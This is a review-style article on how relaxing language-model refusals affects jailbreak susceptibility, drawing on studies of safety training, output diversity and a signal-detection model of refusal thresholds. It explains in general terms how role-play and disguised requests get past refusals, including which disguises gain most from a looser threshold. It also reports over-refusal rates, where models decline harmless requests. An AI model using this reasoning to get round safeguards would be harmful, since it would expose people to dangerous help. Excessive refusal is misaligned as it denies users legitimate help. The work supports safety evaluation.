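# Effects of relaxing model refusals on jailbreak susceptibility

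## Refusals, jailbreaks and variety in model answers

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things such as weapons, fraud and abuse. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs or ways of using a model that get it to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Safety training also makes models refuse some harmless requests and give more similar answers to the same question. Both effects give developers a reason to relax refusals, which means changing the training, the prompt or the way the model picks its words so that it refuses less often or less uniformly. Relaxing refusals may, however, make jailbreaks easier.

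### How training produces a refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any text so far, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A response, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out, comes from drawing one token from that distribution, adding it to the text, and drawing again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

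P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, represents a model's possible outputs as a tree in which each path is a text the model could produce. The probabilities of all the complete answers to a prompt add up to 1. Two models with the same vocabulary share the same tree and differ only in the probabilities they assign to its paths. The tree includes refusals, gibberish and the speech of other characters, alongside the familiar assistant's answers. Safety training therefore makes a harmful answer improbable without removing it from the tree.

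A base model, which has only been pretrained on web text, has had little training to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models and their chat versions. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, compared with 0% for its chat version. For Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% for the base model and 2.1% for the chat version.

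Models learn to refuse harmful prompts mostly through two kinds of training. In one of these, supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on example prompts paired with good answers. Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make every token of the good answer more probable given the tokens before it. If the good answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal, refusals become more probable and other answers become less probable, because the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1.

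Preference training teaches a model from comparisons between answers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings as a score, and the chat model is trained to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no scoring model. It trains directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) builds training pairs by having the model answer each harmful prompt three times. A prompt yields a pair only if the model produces both a refusal of its own accord and an unsafe answer. The refusal becomes the chosen answer and the unsafe answer the rejected one, so the pairs come only from prompts that the model refuses inconsistently.

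Developers also have to decide which requests a model should refuse. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI sorted requests by content and assigned each category one of three responses: a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. In a hard refusal, the model briefly apologizes and says it can't help. In a soft refusal, it also declines, but with more care, for instance by acknowledging the distress of someone who asks about self-harm. During training, a grader model checked each answer against short statements, such as that it declines the request or sounds judgmental, and a weighted sum of the results formed part of the reward.

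The effect of each training stage is easiest to see in an open model whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the stages of Olmo 3 7B on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 3.0% in the standard instruction-following version. DPO then raised it, and the rate was 3.9% after a final round of reinforcement learning. A second test set showed a similar pattern with a larger rebound, from 35.4% to 4.8% and then 9.8% after the final stage. In this model, at least, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in unsafe answers, and later training reversed a little of it. However, an answer counted as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, so off-topic rambling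 from the base model scored as safe, and the model probably refused less often than the 39.0% figure suggests.

Much of the change from training happens in the first few words of a response. Qi and colleagues found that about 96% of each chat model's responses to their harmful instructions opened with the same one or two stock phrases, like "I cannot". The chat and base models also differed far more in their probabilities for the first tokens than for later ones. Training can also affect later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measured how far each lowered the probability of unsafe answers token by token. The staged version lowered it about three times as much in total, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens.

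### Counting jailbreaks and false refusals

A safety test gives a model plainly worded harmful requests, and a jailbreak test disguises or reframes the same requests to measure how much worse the model does. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran both on eight models with downloadable weights. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but results varied widely between models. The three smaller models worsened by about 21 percentage points, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues don't yet know why, but they suggest that these larger models may refuse prompts because they look like jailbreaks, whatever they ask for.

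The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given test. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where the xᵢ are N attempts to bring about a harmful behaviour y, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to each, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Two attack success rates are comparable only if the tests behind them match. Under the phrase-matching metrics of earlier work, Mazeika and colleagues found, merely changing how many tokens the model could generate shifted the rate by up to 30%. Their definition also assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Each prompt then has one answer, and the score contains no information about the answers the model might have given on another draw.

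The opposite error is a false refusal, or over-refusal, in which the model declines a request it could have answered safely. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) give the example of Llama 2 refusing to answer a question about where to buy a can of coke.

Four benchmarks recur in this research. HarmBench uses 510 harmful behaviours to test automated attacks against models and their defences. JailbreakBench, from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), tests attacks and defences on 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and keeps a public archive of results so that others can reproduce them. XSTest checks for false refusals with 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench, from Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), also checks for false refusals, but on a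 larger scale, with 80,000 safe prompts near the borderline, about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that agree to everything. Some of these benchmarks are old for this field, but *Olmo 3* (2025) still includes HarmBench and XSTest among its safety tests.

Models that reject more toxic prompts also tend to reject more safe ones, though there are exceptions. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rejection rates. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a newer audit on OR-Bench, found false refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% across models. The model with the highest rate still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests.

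### Four ways to relax a refusal

"Relaxing refusals" can mean several things, and they act on different parts of the process described above.

The simplest way to relax a model's refusals is to have it refuse fewer borderline requests. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should get an answer, and so should someone who wants a model to classify hateful text without writing any. Developers can change which requests a model refuses by retraining it, or simply by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When Röttger and colleagues ran Llama 2 without its original system prompt, outright refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%.

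A developer might instead have the model refuse the same requests but vary the wording. *Refuse without Refusal*, a 2026 study, tried this by replacing a single stock refusal in the training data with 15 phrasings, some formal, some warm and some curt.

Raising a setting called temperature makes a model's answers more random without retraining. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and a lower one sharpens them. At a higher temperature, the model picks less probable tokens more often, and for a harmful prompt those may include the first token of a harmful answer.

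A user or developer can also ask the model to speak as a novelist, a historical figure or a political opponent, and the default assistant is only one such character. In Rios-Sialer's account, a role given in the prompt moves the model to a different part of the tree, which has its own probabilities, so refusals may be less likely there. Role-play and template attacks were among the most effective categories in Maple and colleagues' tests.

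### Where variety is welcome and where it is not

Each of these changes makes a model's answers less uniform in some respect, and whether that is good depends on what the answers are for. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, places model outputs on a line from homogeneous to heterogeneous and identifies which end is desirable for each purpose. Factual questions call for uniformity, because answers that stray from the truth are errors. Brainstorming, fiction and fair representation of different groups of people call for variety. Safety calls for uniformity, because a model should hold to its limits however the user phrases, translates or dramatises the request.

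A single prompt can require both consistency and variety. Dhingra gives the example of a person asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The answer should never vary on dangerous doses or medical facts, but it should offer a range of treatments. The same conflict arises across the whole model, because training it for one purpose changes its answers for all others. Dhingra cites earlier research that attributes sameness in creative writing to safety-driven training. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

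Dhingra's framework is a conceptual argument without experiments, and it explicitly leaves aside the mechanisms that change how much outputs vary, such as sampling, prompting and stages of training. It can explain why a developer would want uniform refusals and varied stories from the same model, but it doesn't show whether making the stories more varied would make the refusals less uniform.

It also conflates two kinds of consistency. A model can be consistent across different phrasings of a request, which is mostly what resistance to jailbreaks requires, or across repeated answers to one prompt, which is what measures of output diversity usually capture. A model using greedy decoding gives the same answer each time it receives a prompt, but a rephrased request may still jailbreak it.

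### Deciding and wording

Dhingra also observes that in factual and coding tasks, surface variation is harmless if the substance stays the same. For example, two programs can look different and compute the same result. This also applies to refusals, since a model can vary the wording of a refusal and still decline the request every time.

Information theory makes this exact. Let Y be the model's full answer to a prompt and D the decision it contains, to refuse or to answer. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how unpredictable something is, and the total splits cleanly in two:

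H(Y) = H(D) + H(Y | D)

The first term is the unpredictability of the decision to refuse or answer, and the second is the unpredictability that remains in the text once the decision is known. Suppose model A refuses a harmful request 99 times in 100, choosing evenly among 15 sentences, while model B refuses 80 times in 100, always with the same sentence, and each model has just one harmful answer that it gives the rest of the time. Model A's output then has about 3.95 bits of entropy, of which only 0.08 come from the decision. Model B's has 0.72 bits, all from the decision. A general measure of output diversity would therefore make model A look much more permissive, although it is safer because it gives the harmful answer less often.

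Real models show the same split between wording and decisions. Röttger and colleagues noticed that nearly all of GPT-4's outright refusals took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", while other models refused at length and in varied language. GPT-4's decisions were less consistent than its wording. When asked very similar, harmless questions about the private details of fictional characters, it flatly refused 52% of the time and otherwise mostly answered.

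Searching for stock phrases can detect refusals, but the absence of such phrases is poor evidence that a model has done something harmful. Cui and colleagues used this method to spot refusals, and the results differed from GPT-4's judgments by 2.4% or less for the two models they checked. But when Chao and colleagues tested a phrase-matching rule as a judge of whether a jailbreak had worked, it agreed with human experts only 56.0% of the time, against 90.7% for the best language model they tried. A third of their examples were harmless prompts, where a good answer contains no refusal phrase and the rule is likely to count it as a successful jailbreak.

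The decision to refuse and the wording of the refusal are separable in principle, and developers can train them separately. Mu and colleagues, for example, gave judgmental refusals a lower reward than polite ones, and gave answers that complied with the request a lower reward than either. In practice, the two may be harder to separate. If safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, the opening words nearly determine whether the model refuses, and anything that spreads probability over more openings could shift some of it to openings that lead to compliance. If the training reaches deeper, the model could vary its phrasing freely and still refuse. Both outcomes are mathematically possible, so only experiments can settle whether more variety in general also makes the model less likely to refuse.

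## How safety training narrows answers, and what restoring variety does

Preference training makes refusals more probable and makes a model's other answers more alike, and one formula describes both effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises the average reward of the model's answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

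The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The best possible solution, which Skobelev, Fithian and Han restate in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here x is the prompt and y is a complete answer. π_ref(y | x) is the answer's probability under the starting model, r(x, y) is its reward, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. π\*(y | x) is the answer's probability after ideal training. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each result by the total over all answers gives probabilities that sum to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

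### What the penalty does to harmful and harmless answers

The formula multiplies the ratio of any two answers' starting probabilities by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. When β is small, even a slight gap becomes a large factor, so the highest-reward answer gets nearly all the probability, while a large β keeps the trained model close to the starting one.

In an invented example, the starting model gives a harmful answer 80% of the time and refuses the other 20%, so the odds of the harmful answer are 4 to 1. The refusal earns 1 more point of reward. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(−10), or about 0.000045, and the harmful answer's probability falls to about 0.02%. At β = 0.5, the factor is exp(−2), or about 0.135, and the probability falls only to about 35%. The same model can also write two good endings for a story, which are equally probable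 before training, and one earns 0.1 points more than the other.

| β | Reward gap in favour of refusing | Harmful answer after training | Split between the two story endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.02% | 73% to 27% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 35% | 55% to 45% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.02% | 55% to 45% |

Raising β alone makes the stories more varied and the model much less safe. If the developer also raises the reward gap for harmful answers from 1 to 5, the refusals return and the stories stay varied. Only the ratio of the gap to β matters, so a larger gap can offset a higher β.

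As long as rewards are finite, exp(r/β) is positive, so any answer that the starting model could give, including a harmful one, keeps some probability. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly concludes, from tests that sampled many answers to each harmful request, that safety training may make harmful behaviour less probable without excluding it.

Real training only approaches this optimum, and the formula applies to each prompt separately. If training never scored answers to a particular jailbreak, the model's response to it depends on how well its refusals generalise.

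### Why equally good answers narrow too

The formula doesn't fully explain mode collapse, because under it two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the starting model. One explanation is that some training omits the KL penalty. Without it, putting all the probability on one of several equally rewarded answers is an optimal solution, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization*.

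Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, find another cause in the people who rate answers. Psychologists have long known that people prefer familiar, predictable text. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as the true quality of the answer, r_true, plus a bonus for being typical, α · log π_ref(y | x). Substituting this into the optimum gives

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

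If α is positive, γ is above 1, so typical answers become more probable and unusual ones less probable. With γ = 2, for example, a joke that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and looked at which answer the raters found more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

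In this account, the exponent γ causes mode collapse, which narrows the range of jokes, and the gap in r_true causes refusals. A developer could therefore, in principle, remove the effect of the raters' preference for typical text without weakening refusals. Removing it might even strengthen them, because a bonus for typical text makes refusals less likely when the starting model is more likely to give a harmful answer than to refuse.

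### Where post-training loses variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B through post-training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics and fiction, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

The Think version, which reasons in writing before it answers, lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 4 points in DPO, then regained 4 points in reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues link the early loss to its training examples, which came from only two teacher models. The Instruct version, which answers directly, began from the Think version's fine-tuned model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity when it trained on broader data. It was still 38% below the base model after supervised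 fine-tuning, and it lost another 23 points in DPO and 5 in reinforcement learning. The Think version ended with 38% of the original diversity and the Instruct version with 34%.

In Latif and colleagues' safety tests of the Instruct stages, supervised fine-tuning brought nearly all of the drop in unsafe answers. The later stages removed another 28% of the base model's diversity, yet unsafe answers became slightly more common. Much of the narrowing in this model therefore brought no gain in safety. This comparison is rough, because the diversity figures come from ordinary tasks and are weak evidence of how varied the model's answers to harmful requests were.

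Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions trained directly with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. But they missed the stage in which the Instruct version learned most of its refusals, so the result doesn't show that a safe model can stay equally varied.

The answers lost variety mostly in meaning. On creative writing, the Think version's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model can thus say much the same thing in many different words, as it would if it refused every time but changed the wording.

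Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83.4% of the drop in diversity remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a programming test, where the rest came from wrong answers disappearing. Developers similarly use safety training to remove harmful answers, so they want some of the fall in diversity on harmful prompts.

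Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt coincide, or how similar they are on average, and divided this by the same figure for human answers. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and below 1 means it varies too much. Before fine-tuning, three of their four small chat models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions.

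Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the coincidence rates of the target answers and the model's answers differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. For example, if the divergence is 0.01, the rates differ by at most 0.1. So with enough data, fine-tuning reproduces whatever variety the data contains. For a harmful prompt, that variety could be many ways of wording a refusal. The guarantee covers prompts like those in the training data, but jailbreaks are often unlike them, and the researchers didn't test harmful requests.

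### Training that rewards variety

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) lists several methods that counter mode collapse by changing how developers build the training data. One is Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO; Lanchantin et al., 2025), which uses the same training objective as DPO but chooses the preference pairs differently.

For each prompt, the model generates a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO typically uses the best answer as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one. DivPO instead uses the most unusual answer among the high scorers and the most common answer among the low scorers. A threshold ρ sets how wide these two groups are. At ρ = 10%, the upper group contains every answer whose score lies in the top tenth of the range between the worst and best scores. Lanchantin and colleagues tried several definitions of "unusual",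 such as low probability under the model or the presence of rare words.

The DivPO experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When asked to invent people, the original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. DivPO produced up to 45.6% more diverse personas than DPO, with better quality, and raised diversity by 74.6% on a story-writing task. Neither task involved harmful requests.

DivPO's effect on harmful requests would probably depend on the threshold ρ. Suppose refusals score between 0.9 and 1, a partly harmful answer scores 0.7 and a fully harmful one scores 0. At ρ = 10%, only refusals enter the upper group, and DivPO trains the model to give an unusual refusal. At ρ = 40%, the partly harmful answer enters too, and DivPO may choose it because it is rare. If the whole pool consists of refusals, the rejected answer is a common refusal, and training makes it less probable. Karouzos and colleagues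 cite earlier work in which DPO shifted probability to unintended outputs, so some of the lost probability might go to harmful answers.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a method called MoDA, for mode-conditioned diversity alignment, which lets a user turn variety on and off. During training, the system prompt gives the model one of six numbered roles without describing them, and the model answers each prompt once in each role. Leaving out the role afterwards gives the model's standard behaviour. The reward for each answer is, in simplified form,

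reward = quality + gate × diversity − penalties

Diversity is the distance in meaning between an answer and the most similar of the other five. The gate is 1 if the answer's quality score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer gets no credit for being unusual. The penalties are for excess length, switching languages and bad formatting.

When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, a MoDA-trained Qwen3-8B gave 40 different shades, 122% more than the original model. On a separate set of open-ended prompts, its diversity score rose from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. Its average score on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. The gate seems to matter, because accuracy in the varied mode collapsed when the researchers rewarded diversity alone. They didn't test MoDA on harmful requests, and they list more varied unsafe outputs among its risks.

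A gate that gave unsafe answers no diversity credit could, in principle, confine the variety to safe answers. Nobody appears to have shown that this works. MoDA's existing gate wouldn't guarantee it, because the threshold depends on how the starting model answers the same prompt. MoDA scores five of the starting model's answers and sets

threshold = lowest score + k × (highest score − average score)

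where k is a constant. If four of the five are refusals that score 1 and the other is a harmful answer that scores 0, then with k = 1 the threshold is only 0.2. A partly harmful answer that scores 0.3 would then earn credit for being different. The gate would be weakest on prompts that the starting model already refuses inconsistently. A fixed safety threshold would avoid this problem, but it would still need a judge that can recognise harm in a disguised request.

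### Asking for variety in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which requires no retraining. The user asks the model for several answers at once, with an estimated probability for each. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time and recovered 66.8% of the base model's.

This result seems to conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes at the time of use can't solve diversity collapse on their own. They based that conclusion partly on an experiment in which they stopped the Think models from reasoning before answering, which lowered accuracy and didn't restore diversity. They didn't try verbalized sampling, and the two results are compatible if a model can still produce varied answers but rarely does in response to an ordinary prompt.

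Verbalized sampling is also the only method here for restoring variety that has been tested directly for safety. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, Zhang and colleagues ran more than 350 potentially risky prompts, and the models still refused over 97% of them. If the method restored everything the base model might say, refusals should have fallen much further, since base models often comply with harmful requests. The method seems to restore variety mostly among acceptable answers, as Zhang and colleagues' formula would predict if typicality narrows the jokes and true quality drives the refusals. The high refusal rate doesn't show whether the method makes jailbreaks easier. Testing that would require comparing attack success rates with and without it.

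### Diversity and safety across training methods

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured diversity and safety together. They started with LLaMA-7B, an old base model, and fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. They then trained copies of the result on a mixture of ordinary and safety data, using four methods:

- PPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback
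- DPO
- KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning

They also tried best-of-N, which samples 16 answers from the fine-tuned model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest.

The table shows the results at temperature 1.0. Diversity is a combined score for answers to ordinary instructions, and a higher score means the answers are more varied. The other columns show how often each method produced harmful answers to three sets of harmful requests. The safety training data came from the first set, PKU-SafeRLHF.

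| Method | Diversity | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.469 | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| DPO | 0.474 | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 0.480 | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| KTO | 0.459 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 0.485 | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| Best-of-N | not measured separately | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |

The models' diversity scores are almost the same, but their rates of harmful answers differ greatly. Part of the difference comes from the data, since the model with only supervised fine-tuning was trained without safety examples. But the DPO and ORPO models were trained on the same mixture, and the ORPO model still gave harmful answers about 19 times as often as the DPO model on DataAdvisor.

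A measure of variety based only on meaning separates the methods more clearly. On ordinary instructions, supervised fine-tuning scored 0.258, DPO 0.246 and KTO 0.216, while PPO and ORPO scored slightly above the baseline. KTO was the least varied by this measure, yet it gave more harmful answers than DPO on all three sets, so less variety on ordinary prompts didn't reliably come with more safety.

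The safer models wrongly refused between 0.6% and 1.5% of ordinary instructions, so their safety didn't come from refusing everything. However, this test is easy because few of those instructions sound dangerous. The harmful requests were also direct, so the comparison doesn't show which methods would best resist jailbreaks.

Variety can help safety in best-of-N selection, which can return a refusal only if at least one of the 16 answers is a refusal. Selection cut harmful answers by more than half on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the fine-tuned model often answered safely, but by only about a fifth on DataAdvisor, where safe answers were rare.

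### Variety in values

Variety in training can also come from the people who judge the answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85.3% of cases. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings and compared ways of handling the disagreement.

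Keeping every rating lowered the models' toxicity scores by 0.242 on average, compared with 0.158 for taking a majority vote and 0.039 for using only answers on which all raters agreed. Some of this advantage may come from having more training data, because a vote reduces several ratings to one and requiring full agreement discards most answers. But averaging the ratings also leaves one per answer, and it lowered toxicity by 0.229, so keeping information about disagreement probably helped in itself. Ali and colleagues measured toxicity at temperature 0 and did not test jailbreaks or the variety of the models' answers.

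Training on only one side of a disagreement can also weaken a model's ability to take the other side when told to. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of cultural questions, such as individual freedom over duty to the group. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, their ability to take the other side declined, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Extra training in recognising the views restored much of this ability and largely preserved the default.

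Losing the ability to depart from its default is a defect when a model answers cultural questions, but it might be useful against harmful requests, because role-play jailbreaks also ask the model to depart from its default. Restoring the ability without limits could make such jailbreaks easier, though Dierking and colleagues didn't test this.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a training objective that lets the developer specify how often each perspective should appear. In theory, this changes the balance between perspectives while leaving the relative probabilities of answers within each one as ordinary reward training would set them. If the two perspectives were refusing and complying, a developer could set refusals close to 100% for harmful requests and still allow many ways of phrasing them. The researchers tested the objective only on cultural values, where it moved the balance of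 views closer to the target while raising the reward on a separate value.

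## Refusing less often versus telling harmful requests apart better

A developer can reduce false refusals by making a model less ready to refuse requests in general, or by making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These two changes have different effects on jailbreaks. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, measures them separately.

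### Discriminability and criterion

The theory starts from two rates. H, the hit rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and FA, the false alarm rate, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Discriminability (d′) and the refusal criterion (c) are then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that refuses harmful and harmless requests at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

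The formulas assume that requests vary in how harmful they look to the model. This apparent harmfulness follows a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless requests and a curve of the same shape centred on d′ for harmful ones. The model refuses any request whose apparent harmfulness is above a threshold of d′/2 + c. Relaxing refusals by raising the threshold increases c without changing d′, while better discrimination increases d′, the distance between the centres of the two curves.

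A hypothetical model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2.49. If its developer cuts refusals of harmless requests to 5% and d′ stays the same, the model will refuse only 80% of harmful requests. To keep refusing 95% of them, it would need a d′ of about 3.29.

| Setting | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
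| Strict | 20% | 95% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Relaxed | 5% | 80% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Better discrimination | 5% | 95% | 3.29 | 0 |

In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the model with the most false refusals had a false refusal rate of 40.70% and answered 11.70% of harmful requests. By the same arithmetic, its d′ is about 1.4. If its developer cut false refusals to 5% by moving only the threshold, the model would answer about 59% of harmful requests.

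### Why relaxing costs more on disguised requests

If a jailbreak's disguise makes every harmful request look one unit less harmful on the d′ scale, the strict setting answers about 26% of the disguised requests and the relaxed setting about 56%. Relaxing the model raises the share of harmful requests it answers by 30 percentage points when they are disguised, compared with 15 when they are plain.

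Most plain harmful requests lie well above the refusal threshold, so raising it a little lets few of them through. Disguising the requests moves the middle of the bell curve, where most of them lie, close to the threshold, so the same change lets many more through. A developer who tested only plain requests would therefore underestimate how many more harmful requests the change lets through.

In this model, a looser threshold helps an attacker most when the disguise is moderately effective, and less when it is very good. When the disguise hides three units of harmfulness, the strict setting already answers 91% of the requests, and the relaxed one answers 98%.

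The setting with better discrimination answers 26% of requests under the one-unit disguise, the same as the strict setting, but makes only a quarter as many false refusals. This assumes the disguise still hides only one unit. If the model had improved by paying more attention to alarming words, a disguise that removed those words would undo much of the improvement. Real requests may not follow two neat curves of equal width, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how any actual model will behave.

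### System prompts mostly change the criterion

A system prompt is the easiest way to change how often a model refuses. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested whether it changes discriminability (d′) or response bias (c). They wrote eight kinds of system prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or offering safe alternatives. Each kind came in three levels of clarity and three wordings, for 72 prompts in all. They gave 13 models the same requests under these prompts and calculated d′ and c from the refusals.

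They report the effects as partial η², the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors in the analysis are set aside.

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The choice of model had the largest effect on both how readily models refused and how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. The system prompt affected how readily they refused much more than how well they told requests apart. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusing (average criterion 0.302) than under prompts that emphasised answering (0.553). At the study's average d′ of about 2.4, that difference means refusing roughly 81% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of harmless requests instead of 4%.

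More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse. The average criterion fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones, and to 0.363 for prompts that also said what to do in uncertain cases. Average d′ hardly changed, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. A longer and clearer safety prompt may therefore make a model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, without making it better at telling them apart.

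Prompts that favoured answering had an average d′ of 2.46, slightly higher than the 2.25 for prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. So telling a model to be helpful didn't, on average, make it worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. It did raise the threshold for refusing, which, on the reasoning above, should make moderately good disguises more effective. Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't test this, because their harmful requests were plain ones from HarmBench and XSTest.

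The evidence is also limited for the most capable models. The researchers tested ten open-weight models on 850 requests under each prompt, but to save money they tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30. Only 8 of the 28 requests used to compare all 13 models were harmful, so one changed answer could move a model's hit rate under one prompt by 12.5 percentage points. The main pattern held in this comparison, where the kind of prompt had an effect of 0.060 on d′ and 0.215 on c, but the scores of individual models are less certain.

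A high d′ on plain requests also doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest d′ of the 13 models, at 4.08, but the safety organisation FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it broke the model's safeguards for under $300. The test measured how much it costs to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up in the same test.

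The hit rate also counts only refusals, so when a model responded to a harmful request with a clarifying question or a safe completion (an answer that helps as far as safety rules allow), Gupta and Tanwisuth counted it as a failure to refuse. Clarifications alone made up about a third of all responses. A higher c in their data therefore means fewer refusals, but the number of harmful answers may have risen by less. Their automated judge's labels also matched a human rater's on only 68.6% of 105 sampled responses, and most mismatches were over what counted as safe help.

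### Removing the words that trigger false refusals

Developers can also intervene while the model is running, without retraining it. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) observed that false refusals often come from single words such as "bomb", which a model may treat as dangerous even in a history question. They used a standard attribution method to find the words in a prompt that contributed most to a refusal, then tried three remedies: telling the model to ignore those words, having a language model rephrase the request without them, and reducing the model's attention to them.

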